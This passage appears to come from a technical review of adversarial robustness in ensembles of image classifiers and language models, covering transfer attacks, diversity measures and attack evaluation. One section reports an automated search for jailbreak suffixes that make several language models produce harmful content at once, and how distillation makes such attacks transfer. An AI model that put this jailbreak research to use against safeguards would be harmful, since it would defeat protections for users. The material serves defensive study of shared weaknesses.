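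Hardening only some members may not avoid this, because an attacker who has both kinds of network can choose a hardened one as the source. Attacks made on ordinary networks transferred poorly to hardened ones, leaving 48.1% accuracy, but attacks made on hardened networks reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to 26.6%. This asymmetry fits another finding by Jones and colleagues, that a robust network's representations overlap asymmetrically with those of ordinary networks.

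The hardened networks had trained against perturbations of 2/255, but the transfer test used 16/255. Direct PGD attacks reduced their accuracy to between 20% and 41% at 2/255 and to below 13% at 5/255, so at 16/255 hardening offered little protection against any competent attack. The study shows that hardened networks share many weaknesses once the attacker exceeds the budget they trained for, but it provides much less information about ensembles attacked within that budget.

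A larger budget may also exaggerate the role of adversarial training. Networks adversarially trained with small perturbations make better sources for transferred attacks, while those trained with large ones make worse sources. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this pattern to two competing effects. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so a gradient computed at the original image remains useful further from it. But it also makes the gradient less similar to those of ordinarily trained targets, and with strong adversarial training this second effect is larger.

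They compared substitutes trained in many ways and measured how well gradient similarity and smoothness each predicted attack success against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 4/255, the correlation was 0.91 for gradient similarity and 0.54 for smoothness. At 16/255, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. Smoothness, which hardening improves, therefore matters a great deal at the budget used in *Defense That Attacks*.

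Adversarially training both networks changed the similarity of their gradients surprisingly little. The average cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 was 0.141 with ordinary training and 0.178 with adversarial training. The first-order count of shared directions, with α at 0.2, is 14 for both values. This evidence suggests that adversarially trained networks share more weaknesses mainly because their gradients stay reliable over a longer distance, rather than because the gradients start out much better aligned.

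### When hardening is worth the extra overlap

The count of 14 is based on α staying the same after hardening, but hardening is mainly meant to raise α, the share of the largest possible increase in loss that an attack needs. If hardening halves the length of both gradients, α doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Two hardened networks with a cosine of 0.178 then share only 3 orthogonal directions. Even if hardening made their gradients identical, they would share 6, fewer than the 14 that the ordinary pair shares. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of shared directions even when it makes the networks more similar.

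The same trade-off can be expressed in terms of images. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two members on a share η of images, and that these are the same images for both. Let s be the fraction of those images on which one perturbation fools both members at once. A joint attack then fools both on a share ηs of all images. If the ensemble picks a member at random, Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula for the best attack's average success rate becomes

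η(1 + s) / 2

The table uses invented values to show how the two quantities interact.

| Members | Fooled individually (η) | Of these, fooled together (s) | Attack must fool both | Random choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Mildly hardened | 70% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| Strongly hardened | 50% | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| Strongly hardened, all weaknesses shared | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

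Hardening reduces the share of images that fool both members only if the individual failure rate, η, falls by a larger factor than the overlap, s, rises. Mild hardening does not meet this condition, so it weakens the ensemble if an attacker must fool both members, although it strengthens the ensemble under random choice. Strong hardening helps under both rules unless the members end up sharing every weakness, and even then the ensemble is no weaker than the ordinary pair.

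Ensembling also helps less when the members are hardened. Choosing at random between two ordinary members lowers the attacker's success from 100% to 75%, but choosing between two strongly hardened ones lowers it only from 50% to 45%. Mixing architectures helps less too, even if hardening doesn't change its effect on s. If a second architecture lowers s by 20 percentage points in both cases, it reduces the attacker's success by 10 points against ordinary members but only 5 points against strongly hardened ones.

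Diversity methods have produced only small measured gains in ensembles of adversarially trained networks. Three adversarially trained ResNet-18s kept 60.1% accuracy under the black-box attacks in *LOTOS*. Clipping them raised this to 60.9%, and separating their layers raised it to 61.7%. These differences were no larger than the margins of error. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training reduced robustness to joint attacks at larger budgets.

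Hardening each network seems to help much more than mixing architectures, including against joint attacks. Xu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained pair of spiking networks resisted a joint attack much better than ordinary mixed pairs did. The difference was large enough that, even if the attack missed some shared weaknesses, a defender would probably gain more from hardening two similar networks than from combining two very different ordinary ones.

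## How many attacks it takes to break a pool of models

An attacker who faces many models can use several different perturbations, each of which breaks part of the group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many the attacker needs. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, starts from a pool of M models and one input, such as a photograph. The attacker prepares several altered versions of the input, all within the perturbation budget, and a model counts as broken if at least one version fools it. The score is

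(smallest number of altered inputs that together break a chosen share of the pool) / M

averaged over many inputs. If no set of allowed inputs can break that share, the score is 1 by definition. A low score means that a few attacks break most of the pool.

Suppose an attacker can fool each model in two pools of ten. In the first pool, one perturbation fools all ten models, so the score for breaking the whole pool is 0.1. In the second, the models form five pairs, and each pair has a weakness that no other model shares, so the attacker needs five perturbations and the score is 0.5. The individual failure rate is 100% in both pools and doesn't show this difference. Pairwise transfer scores, such as those for the 69 ImageNet classifiers, would show only part of it.

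The measure suits models that different companies run separately, because the attacker can send each one a different input. The members of an ensemble all receive the same input, so the score for breaking the whole pool doesn't show how well they would resist as an ensemble. Suppose nine of ten models share one weakness and the tenth has its own. Breaking all ten takes two perturbations, as it would if the pool had two groups of five, each with its own shared weakness. But one perturbation could defeat a majority vote in the first pool and not in the second. Computing the score for several fractions of the pool, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, shows this difference, because breaking 60% of the models takes one perturbation in the first pool and two in the second.

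### Estimating the smallest number

Finding the smallest number of attacks exactly would mean searching every combination of perturbations, which isn't feasible, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. They run a joint attack on the whole pool, set aside the models it fools, and repeat this on the rest until they have broken the chosen share of the pool. If a joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone and drop it from the search if that fails too.

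The greedy method can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one perturbation fools models 1, 2 and 3 in a pool of six, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first two are enough to break the pool. The greedy method starts with the third because it fools the most models, and then needs the other two to fool models 1 and 6.

There is a limit to this waste, because the task is a version of set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Let k* be the true smallest number, k̂ the greedy estimate and τ the number of models to break. Suppose the joint attack always fools at least a fraction α of the number of remaining models that the best perturbation would fool. Then

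k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

The proof uses the fact that k* perturbations can break all the models still to be broken, so at least one perturbation breaks at least 1/k* of those models. The joint attack breaks at least α/k* of them, so the number remaining shrinks by at least that proportion at every step.

For ten models and a perfect attack, the estimated number of attacks is at most 3.3 times the true number. If α is one half, it is at most 5.6 times the true number. If the true number is 2, the bound is then 11, which is more than the ten models in the pool, so the guarantee has little practical value for small pools.

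A bigger difficulty is that α is unknown. An efficient search that guaranteed any α above zero would also solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any given network has an adversarial example within the budget. A weak search makes a pool look more diverse than it is. If one perturbation fools all ten models but the search finds only perturbations that fool two at a time, the estimate is five attacks instead of one. Because the search can overestimate the number of attacks needed but never underestimate it, a low estimate is good evidence of shared weaknesses, while a high estimate is much weaker evidence of diversity.

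### Three pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. In the first, every model was a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and only the random seeds differed. The second kept this design but varied the training images, the random distortions applied to them and a penalty on large weights. The third varied training in the same ways and also mixed designs, with 16 convolutional networks of several kinds and four fully connected ones. A model counted as fooled if altering the digit changed its answer.

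The mixed pool scored highest. Its lead was large at a maximum-norm perturbation budget of 0.05 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), and it still led at larger budgets.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The mixed pool differed from the first pool in training as well as design. It differed from the second mainly in design, but most of its networks were convolutional, while the second pool had none. The mixed pool was also more accurate, averaging 99.2%, against 98.0% and 98.3% for the other two. It may have contained networks that are harder to fool, which would raise the score even without diversity. Twenty identical copies of a network that no allowed perturbation could fool would score 1, the highest possible value. A pool of 20 convolutional networks of one design, with the same variety of training, would have shown how much of the mixed pool's lead came from mixing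 designs.

The joint attack may also have favoured the mixed pool. It followed the gradient of the models' average loss and kept whichever of three random starts raised that average most, rather than the one that fooled the most models. Such an attack is prone to the gradient domination that Ravikumar and colleagues described, especially when the pool mixes architectures.

### Students of one teacher

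Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested whether distillation from a common teacher creates common weaknesses. They trained a ResNet-18 to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 more images of digits, and continued training the 20 networks of the mixed pool on those labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed. The networks therefore shared more weaknesses after distillation, even though their architectures had not changed.

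The comparison is cleaner than the one between the three pools, because the same networks appear before and after. But all the students trained on the same 240,000 images, and such an accurate teacher probably labeled nearly all of them correctly. Training on those images with human labels instead of the teacher's might have made the networks just as similar. The researchers report no such control.

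In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained one ResNet-18 on ImageNet independently and others as students of a ResNet-50, then tested them all on adversarial images that fooled the ResNet-50. These images fooled the independent network 44.2% of the time and the students 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. The pattern was the same with VGG-19 teachers. When the researchers attacked an unrelated network instead of the teacher, the images fooled students and independent networks about equally often. Distillation had therefore passed on some of the teacher's own weaknesses, rather than just making the students easier to fool in general.

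The effect was modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the two designs are too different for existing distillation methods to overcome. A difference in architecture family may protect a student from inheriting its teacher's weaknesses, though a single pairing is little evidence. The result also doesn't show whether two students of that teacher would share weaknesses with each other.

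### Language models before and after distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested language models with requests for harmful content. They ran an automated search for text that, when added to a request, would get several models to comply at once, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. One pool held five Qwen models and one Llama model, and another held eight models from five developers. They compared the original pools with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then with versions trained further on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

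| Mean number of attacks needed to break every model | Pool of six | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 5.408 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 3.072 | 4.072 |
| After further training on Claude Opus's outputs | 1.728 | 3.824 |

The paper gives the second teacher as Opus 4.6 in its abstract and main results, but as Opus 4.5 in its list of contributions and parts of its appendix. The two versions may belong to different experiments, since the appendix also describes a separate set of eight models trained on outputs attributed to Opus 4.5.

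The first round of training reduced the number of attacks by 25% in the pool of eight but only 6% in the pool of six. The second round reduced it by a further 6% in the pool of eight and 44% in the pool of six. Neither teacher was consistently worse, and other search methods produced the same general trend.

Some of the decline may have causes other than shared weaknesses. A model that complies with the original request counts as broken without an attack, so training that weakens refusals in general also lowers the number of attacks needed. The models in the pool of six started as base models with no safety training. Such a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it follows instructions poorly, and further training could fix that.

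In a third pool, of ten smaller models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered the pool's score for breaking 85% of the models by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The larger drop in the pool's score suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses. It isn't conclusive, because the two measures need not change in proportion even if the amount of sharing stays the same. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs would test this more directly.

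A model may also pick up weaknesses from another model's ordinary outputs. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that training one model on another's harmless answers made attacks on the first transfer better to the second. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models trained in the same way differ in their weaknesses.

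### Mistakes that language models share

There is much more data on language models' ordinary mistakes than on joint attacks. Models could share these mistakes without sharing adversarial weaknesses, but the data show to what extent models from different developers are independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. In the larger collection, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. For typical models that shared neither, the rate was still estimated at about 40%, three times the chance rate.

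More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers.

One objection is that some questions are hard for every model, which would correlate their errors even if the models weren't especially similar. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed similar data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a weakness common to all the models would look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only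 after they added other developers' models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, and 100 people had labelled the same pairs. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below what nine independent judges with the same error rates would achieve. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale.

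The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine models were therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Averages over pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a pool fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. No vote among these models could have given the right answer to those 17 problems, whatever the mix of designs.

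### Design, data and teachers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, so researchers have few chances to test whether a different architecture would make different mistakes. One alternative, Mamba, replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from two other developers. Their similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracies predict and 1 when they agree completely.

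| Pair | Same developer? | Same basic design? | Base versions | Instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Yes | No | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | No | Yes | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | No | Yes | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | No | No | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | No | No | 0.011 | 0.058 |

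Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base versions fit that view, since the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba were more alike than any pair from different developers. The instruction-trained versions fit it less well because transformers from different developers were the most alike, and replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba more than halved the similarity to Llama and Mistral. Architecture therefore seems to have made some difference, although the comparison includes only one Mamba model in two versions.

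Instruction training made every pair more similar, by a factor of four or more for all but the two Falcon models. Goel and colleagues think developers may have used similar instruction data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists related explanations for the similar forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini: overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design. But its correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 overstate the similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

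Shared training data and teachers may matter more than architecture, because different architectures can learn the same misleading patterns from them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found some support for this in image classifiers. They combined a ResNet-50 with a network trained on a different dataset with a different objective. Each was about 76% accurate on ImageNet, but together they reached 83.4%, a larger gain than from combining networks that differed mainly in architecture.

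Choosing models from different families can reduce the correlation between their errors but leave most of the shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 language models in five families on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal signals. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

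The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the partner from the other family accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, that share rises back to 9.8%.

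## Why measures of ensemble diversity disagree

Gorbett and colleagues lowered the correlation between two language models' errors by drawing the models from different families, but the share of errors that both models made barely changed. Such conflicts are common because researchers use "diversity" for several quantities that need not change together, so one ensemble can look more diverse than another on one measure and less diverse on a different one. A weak attack can distort all of these measures.

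### Five measures

Suppose researchers run an attack and record whether each of two members misclassifies each attacked image. Let p₁ and p₂ be the members' failure rates, and let j be the share of images on which both fail. Four common measures follow from these numbers:

- joint failure rate: j
- conditional transfer rate from the first member to the second: j / p₁
- failure correlation: (j − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))
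- error consistency: (o − e) / (1 − e)

In the last formula, o is the share of images on which the members are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted this measure from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to compare convolutional networks with people. A score of 1 means two classifiers are always right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means this happens only as often as chance predicts.

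The fifth measure, the cosine between the members' gradients, doesn't involve failures at all:

g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Even the transfer rate has more than one definition. Suppose an attack made on one member fools that member on 60 of 100 images and the other member on 40, with 36 images fooling both. The conditional transfer rate is 36/60, or 60%. Mahmood and colleagues divide by all attacked images, which would give a transfer rate of 40%. The joint failure rate is 36%, which is only a lower limit on how often an attack designed to fool both members could succeed.

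### Two ensembles that change places

In the next table, each ensemble has two members that fail equally often. The last column shows which ensemble looks more diverse.

| Result on attacked images | Ensemble A | Ensemble B | Looks more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each member | 30% | 60% | – |
| Joint failure rate | 15% | 40% | A |
| Conditional transfer rate | 50% | 67% | A |
| Members both right or both wrong | 70% | 60% | B |
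| Failure correlation | 0.29 | 0.17 | B |
| Error consistency | 0.29 | 0.17 | B |

The members of Ensemble B have less correlated failures than those of Ensemble A, but B is more fragile. B's members fail together on 40% of images, only slightly more than the 36% expected if they failed independently. A's members fail together on 15%, compared with an expected 9%. An attacker who must fool both members therefore succeeds more often against B. If the ensemble picks a member at random, the attacker succeeds on 60% of images against B and 30% against A.

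A defender choosing between these two ensembles should use the failure rates. Correlation and error consistency are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether architecture affects which weaknesses a network has, because they adjust for how often each member fails. Without that adjustment, a mixed ensemble could look more diverse just because its members were harder to fool.

### What error consistency leaves out

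*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency as a rate of copying. Suppose the second member copies the first member's result, right or wrong, on a random fraction of images, and on the rest fails independently at the same rate as the first. Error consistency then equals the fraction copied. The members of Ensemble A behave as if one copied the other on 29% of images, and those of Ensemble B on 17%.

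This simple reading requires equal failure rates. Suppose one member fails on 10% of images and the other on 50%, and every image that fools the first also fools the second. The stronger member has no weakness that the weaker one lacks. Yet error consistency is only 0.2, the highest value that these failure rates allow. The correlation is 0.33, and the conditional transfer rate is 100% from the stronger member to the weaker one and 20% in the other direction.

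The score is uninformative when a classifier is always right or always wrong. Klein and colleagues point out that it is always zero if this is true of just one of the two classifiers. If both are always wrong, the formula divides by zero. This seriously limits the score's use in research on attacks, because strong attacks fool ordinary networks on nearly every image. Klein and colleagues recommend a reference classifier that is right half the time. In an attack experiment, this would mean choosing a perturbation budget at which the members fail on about half the images.

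The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2 even with 400 images. In an experiment of that size, a 0.12 gap like the one between Ensembles A and B could be due to chance.

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare 16 convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes and images whose texture came from a different object. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were, regardless of the networks' design. Even CORnet-S, a recurrent network meant to model the primate visual system, behaved much like ResNet-50. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of this kind and found the same gap between people and networks, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant. These results suggest that convolutional designs offer little diversity on distorted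 images, but the images were not designed to fool a particular network.

Another limitation is that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues designed their own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, partly to correct this. It replaces o with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its output probabilities. For a single input, that is

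Σ q₁(c) q₂(c)

where q₁(c) and q₂(c) are the probabilities that the models assign to answer c, and the sum runs over all answers. If one member is certain that a dog is a cat and the other is certain that it is a truck, the sum is 0, while error consistency treats the image as full agreement.

Whether a measure should count two different wrong answers as a shared weakness depends on how the ensemble combines its members' answers. If it picks a member at random, every wrong answer does the same harm. If it requires unanimity, two different wrong answers lead it to reject the input, which is much better for the defender than a shared mistake. Adam and Speciel likewise regard transferred attacks as dangerous mainly when both models make the same mistake, since a defender can otherwise use the disagreement to detect the attack. But they add that matching mistakes are much more common when an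 attack on an ensemble targets one particular wrong class. A low rate of matching mistakes under untargeted attacks is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Filipiuk and Singh found that diversity measures disagreed about two MLP-Mixers whose accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. When each Mixer was compared with the other networks, the two had different scores on error consistency and on a measure based on right and wrong answers, but similar scores on a measure based on the probability assigned to the correct class. They suggest that the two Mixers may behave much alike, in which case the first two measures mostly reflected the gap in accuracy.

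Kariyappa and Qureshi use the cosine similarity between networks' gradients to estimate how much their adversarial subspaces overlap. This measure can conflict with all the others because it ignores how much an attack must raise the loss to succeed. For example, hardened networks can have more similar gradients than ordinary ones and still share fewer adversarial directions.

### Pairs do not determine the ensemble

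With three or more members, even complete information about every pair doesn't determine how often the ensemble fails. Suppose three members each fail on half the attacked images, and the failures of any two are independent. Every pair then fails together on 25% of images, and the correlation between their failures is 0. The table shows three failure patterns that fit this description. It assumes two classes, so any two wrong answers match.

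| Share of images | Failures come singly or all together | All three fail independently | Failures come in twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No member fails | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| One member fails | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two members fail | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| All three fail | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| **Majority vote is wrong** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |
| Unanimous wrong answer | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Random choice is wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |

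In the last pattern, the third member fails whenever exactly one of the other two does. A majority vote is then wrong three times as often as under the first pattern, even though all the pairwise figures are the same. Under a unanimity rule, the last pattern does better than the first because its three members never all fail together.

Real networks are unlikely to follow such regular patterns, but the gap can still matter. Chen's 67 language models all failed together more than twice as often as predicted from the correlations between pairs.

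### Diversity and the ensemble's error

Researchers had similar doubts about diversity measures well before they began to attack neural networks with small perturbations. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten statistics based on members' right and wrong answers and noted that the field had no generally accepted definition of diversity. Diversity has a proven connection with accuracy in some special cases, but their experiments made them doubt that the measures help build better ensembles in practice.

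In a paper accepted in December 2001, Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers, using ensembles of three on two benchmark datasets. Only two measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of a majority vote. One was "double fault", the rate at which pairs of classifiers fail together. The other was a measure of difficulty, which reflects how the number of correct classifiers varies from input to input. This didn't surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to the ensemble's accuracy, but the result still supports reporting joint failures ahead of correlations.

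*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* offers a more exact account of what diversity contributes. The simplest case is an ensemble that predicts a number by averaging its members' predictions. If y is the correct value, fᵢ one member's prediction and f̄ their average, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. This spread is the ensemble's diversity, and it doesn't depend on the correct value. The bias–variance decomposition separates a model's systematic error (bias) from the error that varies with its training sample (variance). *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) adds diversity as a third term in the ensemble's loss, which designers have to trade off against the other two.

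Suppose the correct value is 10. Members that predict 8 and 14 have an average squared error of 10 and a diversity of 9, so the ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1. Members that predict 9 and 11 have an average squared error of 1 and a diversity of 1, so the ensemble's squared error is 1 − 1 = 0. The second ensemble has a lower error despite being less diverse because its members are more accurate.

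Disagreement can make a majority vote less accurate than its average member. When two of three members are wrong on each input, their average error rate is two thirds, but the vote is always wrong. When only one is wrong, the average is one third and the vote is always right. This is why the three patterns in the table differ.

The theory also averages over inputs from a fixed distribution, not inputs an attacker has chosen, so high diversity on ordinary images doesn't imply high diversity under attack.

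### How the attack distorts the comparison

A weak attack makes the joint failure rate look too low. For the best single networks, this error can be small. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that running 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than 1 percentage point. But the measured robustness of ensembles has often fallen by tens of percentage points when someone attacked them again.

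Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, identify two causes. One is how an ensemble combines its members' outputs. The defences they studied averaged the members' probabilities, which a function called softmax computes from each network's raw scores. This averaging can hide gradients that would be useful to an attack. With two classes, a member that gives the correct class a probability of p contributes its score gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for an undecided member but only about 0.00005 for one whose raw score for the correct class leads by 10, so confident members have almost no influence on an attack on the averaged probabilities.

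The other cause is that diversity training makes the members' gradients point in more different directions, so they partly cancel when an attack adds them together. Such an attack may fool most of the members and still leave the ensemble's answer correct.

An attack can also fool an ensemble while most of its members are still right. Suppose an ensemble of eight adds up its members' raw scores. If seven members prefer the correct class by 1 point each and the eighth prefers a wrong class by 8 points, the wrong class wins. Yu, Gao and Xu fooled in this way several ensembles that added raw scores. Counting how many members an attack fools would miss this weakness. Heterogeneous ensembles may be especially prone to it, because networks of different designs can produce scores on different scales. Filipiuk and Singh warn that an overconfident member can also dominate an average of probabilities.

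Yu, Gao and Xu's attack, MORA (model-reweighing attack), reweights the ensemble's members as it runs. Each member's weight depends on how strongly the ensemble's output responds to that member's output, so the attack concentrates on the members that can most easily change the final answer. A majority vote has no gradient, so the attack replaces each vote with a very steep softmax that approximates it.

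MORA had a higher success rate than earlier attacks whether the ensembles averaged their models' probabilities, added their raw scores or took a vote. Under MORA, most of the ensembles had a robust accuracy at or near 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. These included ensembles trained with methods that penalise shared weaknesses, so the published rankings of those methods may partly reflect how well each resisted older attacks.

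*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already described a related flaw using linear classifiers. When an attack targets the averaged ensemble, a member that it has already fooled still influences the direction of the search. An attack can avoid this by summing a separate loss for each member, with each loss dropping to zero once that member is wrong. The paper also notes that a perturbation can fool the average without fooling every member. An attack designed for averaging therefore gives a poor estimate of the joint failure rate.

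Further evidence suggests that older joint attacks may make mixed ensembles look stronger than they are. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) describes a transfer attack that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weight of each source network. The attack outperformed other recent ensemble attacks, especially in heterogeneous settings.

### Randomized ensembles and an unsuitable attack

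The clearest case of a misleading attack involves ensembles that pick a member at random. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed training one network adversarially, then training a second network of the same design on the adversarial examples that fool the first. When they tested such pairs with PGD, picking between the two networks at random seemed much more robust than using one adversarially trained network.

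Their version of PGD maximised the members' expected loss, which can fail badly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, every step of this attack is equivalent to attacking a blend of the members that may not match any actual member.

Suppose two linear classifiers have orthogonal gradients, and fooling either one takes a perturbation of length 1 along its own gradient. With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can fool one of them, and so succeed half the time if the ensemble picks a classifier at random. But an attack on the equal blend of the two moves the image diagonally between the gradients, which is only 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, along each. This fools neither classifier, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust on that image.

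Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that works through the ensemble one member at a time. For each member, it estimates the shortest path across the decision boundary, adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, and discards the step if it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy. They proved that, for linear classifiers, the attack always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

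| Design of both members | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, expected-loss attack | Random pair, member-by-member attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The random pairs seemed to do 9 to 15 percentage points better than a single network under the unsuitable attack, but they did 3 to 6 points worse than a single network under the suitable one. In a closer test of the ResNet-20 pair, the best policy was to always use the first network.

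*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports a separate test of the same kind of defence. An attack that combined the members' probabilities lowered the ensemble's robust accuracy from the original 60.72% to 37.37%, compared with 45.08% for a single adversarially trained network. The original figure was already suspect, because adversarial examples made on the first member alone had lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 54.60%, further than the supposedly stronger attack on both members had.

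Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE. Because of this training, adversarial examples rarely transferred between them, and each network was about 87% accurate on PGD examples made on another. An ensemble that picked one of the three at random had a robust accuracy of 43.36% under the expected-loss attack and 14.88% under the member-by-member attack, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

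The lower figure implies a large shared weakness. If the ensemble is right only 14.88% of the time, an average of 2.55 of the three members must be wrong on each attacked image, so all three must be wrong on at least 55% of images. Some members may have misclassified a few of those images without any attack, but far too few to explain the result.

### Checks on an attack

No test can prove that an attack has found every shared weakness, but several simple checks can reveal that it has missed some.

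- A joint attack should do at least as much damage as the best single-source attack. The early iterated attack by Strauss and colleagues failed this check, as did the original attack on randomized ensembles. Researchers should run both kinds and count an image as broken if either succeeds.
- Extra effort should never make the ensemble look more robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the expected-loss attack from ten random starts and kept the perturbation with the highest loss, the ResNet-20 pair's robust accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. A higher loss evidently didn't mean a better attack.
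- An attack with many small steps should beat one with a single step, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box one. Before showing that the attacks on the ADP ensemble had stopped too early, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one of them did more damage than PGD, although the two differed only in their starting points.
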